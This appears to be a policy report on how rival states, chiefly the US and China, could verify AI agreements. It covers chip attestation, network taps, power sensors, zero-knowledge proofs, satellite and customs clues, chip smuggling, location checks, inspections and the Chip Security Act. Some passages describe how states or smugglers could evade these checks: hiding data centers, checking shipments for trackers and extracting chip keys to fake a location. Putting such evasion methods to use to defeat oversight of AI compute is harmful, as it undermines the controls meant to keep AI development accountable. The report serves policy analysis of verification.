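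| Analog sensors | Power use fits the declared kind of work | The sensor and the reference recording | Sensors, plus the effort of checking alarms | Laboratory experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The committed model can produce this reply | The mathematics and the checking software | About 70 to 95 times normal GPU time per proved reply with FlashProve | Research prototype for short requests |

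Taps with recomputation currently look like the best way for rivals to verify the rule on untested models, since they can identify the model and link it to a machine and a time. They also require the most from the host, who has to admit foreign equipment and inspectors. A domestic regulator could start with attestation and add the rest later.

The mechanisms are stronger together when their weaknesses differ. A cheater who had compromised a chip's secret key would still have to produce the right network traffic and draw the right current. If, for example, three checks each missed 20% of violations and failed independently, a violation would get past all three 0.8% of the time. But if each check failed only when the same corrupt insider disabled it, all three would fail together, and violations would get past them 20% of the time.

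### Pilots by Amodo and Lucid

Two companies are now building parts of this on real AI servers. Amodo is building a recomputation pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on hashing network data, analyzing power use, designing taps and confirming memory wipes. A rack is a tiny fraction of a large data center, but it is big enough to test practical questions, such as whether the taps keep up with the traffic and how often honestly reported jobs fail the recheck.

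The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the negative ones.

Amodo and Lucid build the technology they advocate, so their confidence that verification is possible is weak evidence. Lucid's arrangement handles this conflict of interest better than an in-house trial would, because the people attacking the system decide what to test and can report that it failed. But a funded team working for months has fewer resources than a major state. Amodo's post describes both companies' projects but reports no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs.

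Amodo is also asking governments and companies which claims they most want to check, so that builders know what to build. Some tools can help verify compliance with many rules, and others with only one. A current sensor tuned to detect training, for example, would be nearly useless for a treaty that allowed training and regulated which models a country could deploy.

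## The case for inspectors, informants and intelligence

A state can avoid attestation, network taps and sensors by running an untested model in a secret data center. Supporters of older methods argue that satellites, customs records, inspectors and informants are the only ways to find such a place, and that governments can start using them now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, but that inspectors could begin visiting data centers and counting chips immediately.

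In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Two depend on special features in the chips. Three require the suspected state to let inspectors into its data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The other five need no permission: satellite and aerial observation, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and informants. The paper calls these five "national technical means", an arms control term that usually refers to satellites and other sensors a state uses to watch another without entering its territory.

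### How a hidden data center might be found

A large cluster of AI chips is hard to conceal because it uses so much power. Suppose each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 chips then draws 15 megawatts, and one of 100,000 draws 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator must remove.

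Commercial satellites can photograph details less than a meter across, which is enough to identify specialized cooling units or the delivery of computing equipment. Infrared images can show the heat from a site that looks ordinary in a photograph. A verifier that knows how much energy enters a building can also estimate how much computing the chips inside could do. It might get the energy figure from meters the host has agreed to or by spying on the electricity grid. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates are coarse and may reveal only large violations.

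Building the data center leaves records too. Customs files might show a region importing far more AI chips than its declared data centers need, and banks could flag unusually large hardware purchases. A regulator checking a domestic company has an easier job than a rival state, because the regulator can usually order the utility and the customs office to hand over their files.

None of these clues is conclusive. The evasions below come from Wasil and colleagues.

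| Clue | How a cheat might hide it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cooling equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water | A factory |
| Electricity use | Put the data center inside a power plant | A smelter or a cryptocurrency mine |
| Chip imports | Make chips at home, or use older ones | A cloud company building up stock |
| Large payments | Buy through shell companies | An ordinary purchase by a holding company |

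Combining clues narrows the search a lot. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that draw more than 15 megawatts, and one of them is a hidden AI data center. If analysts studying satellite images flag the hidden site 90% of the time and each innocent site 5% of the time, they would have about 100 suspects, nearly all innocent. If a check of purchase records then flags the hidden site 80% of the time and each innocent suspect 2% of the time, about two innocent sites would remain. A site flagged by both checks would have roughly a one in four chance of being the hidden data center, which would justify a visit but not an accusation. The two checks together would also miss the hidden site 28% of the time.

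### Counting chips from factory to site

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a cheater may not need a conspicuous data center. Advanced chips still come through a narrow supply chain. The verifier would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then make sure that none moved unnoticed.

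This is the subtraction described earlier, done at every step from factory to data center. The following hypothetical balance is for a country that makes its own chips and exports some of them.

| | Chips | Effect of a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Exported | −600,000 | 6,000 |
| Scrapped | −100,000 | 1,000 |
| Declared at data centers | −1,290,000 | 12,900 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **10,000** | **up to 39,900** |

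The missing 10,000 chips are only half a percent of production. But if the factories produced 1% more than they reported, and the other three figures are each 1% too high, 49,900 chips are actually unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues designed their framework to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, so overlooking a cluster of that size would be a serious failure.

Honest errors would partly cancel out, leaving a typical margin of about 25,000 chips. But a cheat would skew every figure to hide chips, so the verifier has to plan for the full 39,900. Reducing that margin to 5,000 would require every figure to be accurate to about one part in 800. A serial number on every chip would make a margin that small more realistic, because the verifier could match individual chips across the records instead of subtracting totals, and the host would have to explain each missing chip.

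Even a perfect count of chips can be wrong about who owns them. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC's records would have shown ordinary sales to other customers, and the totals could have balanced.

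### Smuggled chips in late 2026

Smuggling is the part of this problem with recent evidence. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips, more than the worst case in the invented balance. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

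American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but smugglers have learned to look for them. According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, the Justice Department alleged in one complaint that smugglers told associates to "check for trackers" before rerouting servers.

A chip can also help to prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a method based on signal delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

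greatest possible distance = 150 kilometers × delay in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip 5 milliseconds after sending it a request. The chip can be at most 750 kilometers away, which rules out China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves much less, because an honest customer's network might be congested.

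The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key. A small computer in Malaysia could then use the key to respond in place of a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Its method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide and that Nvidia could enable the checks with a firmware update. However, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University research center's estimate that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from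 China, but not a declared data center from a secret one in the same city.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On November 30, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the US. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The company has given no start date, and Voltgrid News points out that nobody can tell what share of Nvidia's chips the tool covers without a figure for the total sold.

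Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it. In *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, Faisal (2026) describes a US rule, in effect since November 19, that requires overseas data centers to get a license if they supply more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Checking compliance requires customer records, which front companies can falsify.

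### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters track advanced AI chips sold abroad. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would let them do this by arranging periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, using signal-delay checks, or relying on certifications from an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Certifications have the same weaknesses as other documents, so the law's value for verification would depend heavily on which methods the Commerce Department accepted.

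The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing.

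Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to add it to the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 4.

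According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the act would require ten more government employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people couldn't also visit data centers around the world, so exporters would have to do most of the checking. The act would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

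### Routine and challenge inspections

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a site the host has declared. They compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration, put tamper-evident seals on the servers and install cameras, so that on their next visit they can tell whether anyone has removed anything. They can check a random sample of servers instead of opening every one. If 1% of a data center's 12,500 servers are missing or contain the wrong chips, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

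Inspectors can also visit chip factories to check the production figure, the largest source of error in the invented balance. At an AI developer, they could interview staff, read training records and perhaps review code. To check compliance with the test rule, they would compare what employees say about a model with its recorded test date and the date the company began using it.

A challenge inspection starts from a suspicion about a site, which the host may not have declared. The verifier names the site, and the host has to admit inspectors on short notice. Otherwise the host could remove the servers within days, although it would find it harder to explain the empty halls, heavy power lines and cooling plant left behind. Inspection and intelligence work best together. In the earlier example, satellite images and purchase records reduced 2,000 sites to about three, all of which inspectors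 could visit within a week.

Without challenge inspections, a verifier with good intelligence can only accuse the host, which can deny the accusation. But a state could abuse the right to demand these inspections by using it to look inside a rival's military bases. A treaty could limit the number of challenges each year, although a cheating host could then count how many remain. Alternatively, the treaty could allow the host to cover unrelated equipment during the visit.

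### How access can replace missing technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that states willing to grant more access don't have to wait for better chips. If a chip can't securely report its location, an inspector can count it and point a camera at it. If power readings alone can't distinguish training from other work, temporary access to the code would give the verifier correctly labeled examples to compare with the readings. The electric current sensor that Kimpson tested needed a trustworthy reference recording of this kind.

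Their most practical proposal is to limit the data connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Answering users' questions needs very little outside traffic, since a 300-token reply is only about a kilobyte of text. Training a large model across many groups normally requires them to exchange corrections to its parameters repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code.

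The limit would help enforce a ban on large training runs. It would do little to enforce the rule against using untested models, because one group of 128 chips may be enough to run such a model. Better methods of distributed training could also make the limit less effective by reducing how much data the groups have to exchange.

Giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology, but it also exposes more of the host's secrets. The host will readily accept this only if it fears the other side's AI more than it fears the inspectors.

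### Informants, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues include three layers of verification that rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle uncover any of the violations in their framework, from a false test result to a hidden data center, and none requires new technology. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

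A whistleblower program gives employees a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and rewards. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, the investment firm Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle charges that it had misused customers' money, and three whistleblowers shared $83 million. A person who reports their own government to a foreign verifier takes a far greater risk than a bank employee, and would probably need a way to get their whole family out of the country.

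Regular interviews make it harder for a state to stop people from talking. If inspectors speak privately to a random selection of staff every month, an informant doesn't have to make contact secretly or attract attention by requesting a meeting. Inspectors can also ask several people separately about the same week and compare their answers, so a team that has hidden a training run needs a consistent story about who used which computers and why. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it.

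Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept communications and break into computers without anyone's consent. This makes them especially useful where there is no agreement yet, or where the host has stopped cooperating.

### How many people can keep a secret

A secret data center needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. The sampling formula given earlier applies here too. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of revealing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

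Suppose each person who knows enough to give a useful tip has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year. A project with 50 such people has about a 5% chance of a leak that year, one with 500 has a 39% chance, and one with 5,000 has a 99% chance. A state can reduce the number of people who know enough by telling most workers very little. An electrician, for example, may believe the building is an ordinary data center. The state could reduce the number further by using AI to do more of the research.

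The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely under a coercive state. A security service that reads everyone's messages and threatens their families makes every person less likely to talk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this coercion works, leaving each person with a one in 100,000 chance of talking, and a 20% chance that it fails, leaving each with a one in 200 chance. The average is still about one in a thousand, but the chance of a leak from 5,000 people falls from 99% to 24%, and doubling the staff raises it only to 28%. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether coercion works, so a project's large staff is a much weaker safeguard against secrecy in a police state than in a private company.

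### Small sites and refused visits

A cheat can also spread its chips out. If it puts 50,000 chips in 50 buildings, each building draws about 1.5 megawatts, roughly what a large hospital uses, and no longer stands out in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Dispersal makes training slower and more complicated, and the cheat has to hide 50 sites instead of one. But a state that only wants to run an untested model loses little, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data. Hidden sites therefore make the test rule harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

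The host may also refuse to cooperate. In July, when American lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill, China called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China might be more willing to accept checks that applied equally to both countries, but it has little reason to accept tracking designed in Washington to enforce American export controls.

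The usual remedy is to treat refusing an inspection as a violation. This gives the host a reason to cooperate, but if the host still refuses, the verifier doesn't learn what is in the building. Suppose cheating states refuse 90% of challenge inspections and honest states refuse 30%, because some of the sites contain military secrets. If the verifier initially saw a 20% chance that a state was cheating, a refusal would raise that to only 43%.

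### False tips, secret sources and surveillance

Rewards attract invented tips as well as real ones, and a hostile agency could plant a story to embarrass a rival or waste the inspectors' limited visits. The SEC's approach offers some protection because it pays informants only out of penalties that an investigation has produced. A verifier could hold back most of the reward until inspectors had confirmed the tip. It should also check whether two apparently separate informants got the story from the same person.

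Even accurate intelligence may fail to convince anyone else. If an agency learned about a hidden data center by tapping a phone, showing the recording to other governments would reveal the tap. Without the recording, those governments have to take the agency's word, and a third country may have as little reason to trust the accuser as it has to trust the accused. Baker and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of using intelligence for verification.

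A government can partly avoid the problem by telling inspectors where to look without telling them how it knows. The IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections and to assess what states tell it about their nuclear work. Commercial images also help because anyone can buy and examine them. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used such images to show maintenance and possible expansion at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

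These methods can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A program that collects electricity records, bank transfers and private interviews could help a government track dissidents or steal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to the large-scale use of AI chips and keep whistleblower reports confidential and narrow in scope. If the same tool is used for both monitoring and enforcement, they would require several parties to approve the enforcement. An agreement can impose these limits on its own inspectors, but it has much less control over its members' intelligence agencies, which would probably collect the same information anyway.

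## The case that rivals cannot verify each other at a price they would accept

Inspectors, network taps and spies all tend to collect more information than they need to judge whether a state is complying. Skeptics of AI agreements base their case on this. Their case can hold even if verification is technically possible, as long as a check thorough enough to satisfy one rival would reveal secrets that the other values more than the agreement.

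The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) set out the theory behind this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. Two rivals could save money and keep roughly the same balance of power by cutting their forces in proportion. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival inspect whatever it liked, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states rarely allow this.

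### How much inspectors must see, and how much they may

In the model, one state could secretly arm and the other wants to prevent it. A deal holds only if the first state expects to lose by cheating. Leaving out the discount the model applies to later payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, which can go toward rewarding compliance. *G* is the cheat's gain if the program succeeds, and *k* is the program's cost. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to forfeit, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

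The sooner a secret program is likely to succeed, the more reliably the verifier has to detect it. Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If the program has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the verifier has to detect it at least 33% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the required detection rate rises to 88%.

The tradeoff between transparency and security described earlier also sets an upper limit on openness. The more closely the verifier looks, the more it learns about the other side's weak points, and at some level of openness it would gain more by using that knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to be that open. If the limit for these two states is the openness that gives 60% detection, they can make a deal when secret programs are slow but not when they are fast, even though both would gain from a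 deal.

The model also supports the other side of the debate in one respect. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could make inspections thorough enough to catch any prohibited program immediately, and the other state could then respond as fast as it would have without a deal. A large advantage from cheating therefore rules out an agreement only if thorough inspection is also dangerous for the state being inspected.

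### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman find the tradeoff in three very different settings. One is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and personal security office. The US was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

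Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit their large warships without inspections because a battleship takes years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, where only inspectors could have distinguished military from civilian capacity. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want other countries to discover the "bareness of the cupboard".

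In the early 1980s, the US proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify limits on medium-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

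Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how large the arms races were, not how much of the spending the tradeoff caused. They also selected the cases themselves, and had much less access to internal Soviet discussions than to American ones.

Other scholars put more weight on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully ask how to enforce it. Vaynman's own 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. Coe and Vaynman had answered an older version of this criticism by arguing that domestic hawks are an obstacle mainly because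 the tradeoff prevents the monitoring that would satisfy them. This explains well why hawks who want better inspections oppose a deal, but not why those who would rather win the race do.

The model also favors arms control by assuming that a state will punish any cheating it detects. NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. As in the inspection game, the weaker the punishment, the higher the detection rate needed to deter cheating.

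### Why AI looks like a hard case

With AI, inspectors would need to see more than usual, but hosts could safely show them less because many of the host's secrets are on the machines to be inspected. An inspector can't take a missile home but could copy a model, since it is a file. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up 800 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 11 minutes. The same data center may hold the developer's code and its customers' private conversations. An inspector who learned of an unpublished training method might be able to describe it to others in a paragraph.

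Civilian and military work also share hardware. The same server could process invoices in the morning and analyze pictures of enemy bases in the afternoon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A verifier of the test rule would have to either examine military computers or exempt them. An exemption would let a state run an untested model on any machine it called military. Inspections would require the host to open the places it most wants to keep closed, as Iraq did with the palaces.

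Finally, if a lead of only a few months in AI could turn into a lasting military or economic advantage, both λ and *G* in the formula would be large. Nobody has shown that it could, but leaders will still demand very good monitoring if they suspect it.

An article in War on the Rocks warns that an AI treaty could cover whatever is easy to see and leave out what matters most. It cites the nuclear test ban of 1963, when negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban and left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections. The article presents monitoring the computing used for training as more promising, because data centers and their power supplies are visible, as battleships were in the 1920s. However, nobody can see from outside which model a data center is running.

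### Whether a rival would stop at all

In May 2025, a New York Times columnist asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This is a strong argument against pausing alone but a weaker one against a verified agreement, since verification would be meant to show whether China had paused.

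Skeptics can reply that a hostile state would never sincerely agree to such a limit. NIPP argues this about arms control in general, doubting that opponents will restrict capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The trailing state may also see a pause as an attempt to keep it behind. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that American labs must keep their technological lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the two presidents met in November. Chinese officials could easily conclude that an American offer of mutual restraint was part of the same competition.

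States have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to another War on the Rocks article that looks beyond the US and Russia. A state that completely distrusts its rival can still prefer a limit that binds both if it fears the technology or can't afford an arms race.

### Who would control the system

Even if verification works, it might not be worth adopting, because it could concentrate power. To enforce the rule against untested models, someone has to keep a register of the models that have passed, and whoever keeps it can decide which models anyone may run. A government that keeps the register could delay a competitor's product or refuse to register a model that its political opponents rely on. Equipment that blocks unregistered models is more dangerous than equipment that only reports them, because whoever controls the blocking equipment could switch off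 another country's AI. If the US and China ran the system, smaller states might have to accept monitoring they had no say in.

Protecting secrets can make this problem worse. If a device reports only "match" or "no match", the public can't tell from its output whether officials have changed what it is matching against. Harack and colleagues list several good practices, including making the verification infrastructure transparent while keeping the content of the tests secret. The parties could also require both governments to approve any change to the register, and use devices that can observe but not intervene, such as the network taps described earlier, which copy traffic but cannot stop a chip. These safeguards would limit what one government could do to the other, but they would do much less for people whose own government was abusing the system with the other's consent.

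### Information barriers

Defenders of verification accept that it can expose a state's secrets to its rival, and they look for ways to reduce that risk. Coe and Vaynman themselves name three conditions that help: a third party that inspects everything but reports only on compliance, better sensors for watching from outside, and more open societies. Satellites made the first limits on long-range missiles possible in 1972, but they can't identify an AI model. China won't become an open society for the sake of an AI treaty. That leaves the third party, which both sides must trust not to leak. The CIA's use of inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence shows why a state might not trust one.

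Nuclear researchers have tried to replace the third party with a machine. A treaty to dismantle warheads would require inspectors to confirm that each object submitted was a real warhead without learning anything about its design. The traditional solution is called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from the object, and sealed electronics compare the measurement with what a warhead should produce and show the inspector only a green or red light.

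Both sides have reason to distrust the box. The host worries that hidden circuits will save the measurements for the inspector to retrieve, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to show green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for either side to check.

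### Checking a warhead without measuring it

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) describes an alternative that never records the secret. It compares a test item with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps because it came from a randomly chosen missile on active duty.

1. **Preloading.** The host prepares several arrays of bubble detectors, which register neutrons as visible bubbles and need no electronics. It secretly loads each array with a "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead lets many neutrons through, the array starts with few bubbles, and where it lets few through, the array starts with many.
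2. **Random choice.** The inspector decides at random which array to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item.
3. **Exposure.** A source sends neutrons through each object into the array behind it, adding the object's image to the negative.
4. **Reading.** If the object matches the reference, the image and the negative add up to the same total everywhere. The inspector sees a blank picture.

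The researchers' simulations used a total of 5,000 neutrons. Suppose the reference lets 1,200 neutrons through at one spot, so the host preloads 3,800 there. A genuine test item brings the total to 5,000, while a fake that lets 2,000 through brings it to 5,800, well beyond the random variation of about 70. The inspector knows the expected total in advance, so a blank picture reveals nothing about the design.

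The host could try to cheat by loading one array with the negative of the fake. This works only if the inspector uses that array on the fake, because it would produce a visible pattern on the real warhead. The host therefore has a 50% chance of being caught in one round and about a 97% chance over five independent rounds, above the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for the fifth round in a talk at Los Alamos. The host reveals nothing if it is honest, but if it cheats, it may also reveal how its fake differs from a warhead.

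The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues compared physical objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

### What carries over to AI

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggests that its approach might be useful beyond disarmament, for comparisons or computations on confidential data. The order of steps carries over well to AI. The inspected party fixes its answer first, the verifier then makes a random choice, and an honest party reveals only that the two things being compared match. In AI, a cryptographic commitment to the model replaces the preloaded detectors. Recomputation in a sealed room follows the same order. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that computing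 on private data in this way could let the US and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets.

Bubble detectors have no software for either side to tamper with, but checking an AI model takes computers, which brings back much of the old distrust of the sealed box. Zero-knowledge proofs such as FlashProve avoid some of that distrust by replacing trusted hardware with mathematics, but they require the extra computing described earlier.

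A model is also easier to alter than a warhead. A developer can retrain it slightly in an afternoon or give it new tools. Retraining changes its hash whether the effect is harmless or dangerous, so the parties would have to decide how much change requires a new test. A match also cannot rule out a second warhead in a tunnel or an undeclared model.

### A data center that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues make the most detailed case that states can reduce the burden of verification to a level rivals would accept. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties must cover some of that work.

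They propose that states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers and also set up a mutually verified data center, whose hardware and code both sides have checked. Like the sealed room, this data center would run calculations on private data and release only the agreed result. States could put it on neutral ground, which might reassure the verifier. But the host would find this harder to accept than a sealed room on its own premises, because its most valuable files might have to leave the country.

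They estimated in July 2025 how well states could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
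| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The claim that verification can work for data centers is a forecast that depends on a large effort, and by late 2026 the recomputation pilot covered a single rack. A related recommendation is to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, this should help because an inspection does less harm to the host's security when the building holds fewer other secrets. Separating the sites is also cheap if states do it before they build.

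Weapons and other mobile devices are much harder to verify, for both technical and political reasons. A drone carries its own chip, so monitoring equipment in a data center can't detect what it does in flight. An army may own hundreds of thousands of drones and could load new software just before launch. Inspecting that software might show an enemy how the drone recognizes targets, and therefore how to fool it. Few countries would accept that risk, and the inspection would still show only what the drone was running that day.

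### What American and Chinese researchers propose

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from China, the US and elsewhere. It discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check, and describes three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These seem to correspond roughly to examination by people and institutions, cryptographic proofs, and monitoring of chips and data centers.

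The paper also calls for research and development that both countries can trust. This could matter as much as the choice of method, since each side will suspect a hidden weakness in equipment that only the other designed. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with the authorities.

Chinese interest in verification goes beyond this paper. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that cryptography can prove to outsiders that an event took place without exposing a model's weights or data. None of these researchers can make commitments for a government, but their work shows that Americans aren't the only ones who want verification.

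### What the governments had agreed by December 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced includes verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the May 2026 summit in Beijing and warns that disputes over access, verification and security could derail them.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next session planned for November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes no way for either side to check what the other says. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*,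 Lim and Kok (2026) report that officials had discussed notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but a government that wanted to hide a violation would not use it.

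Donald Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on November 19 (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also reached an understanding on military decisions, but Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

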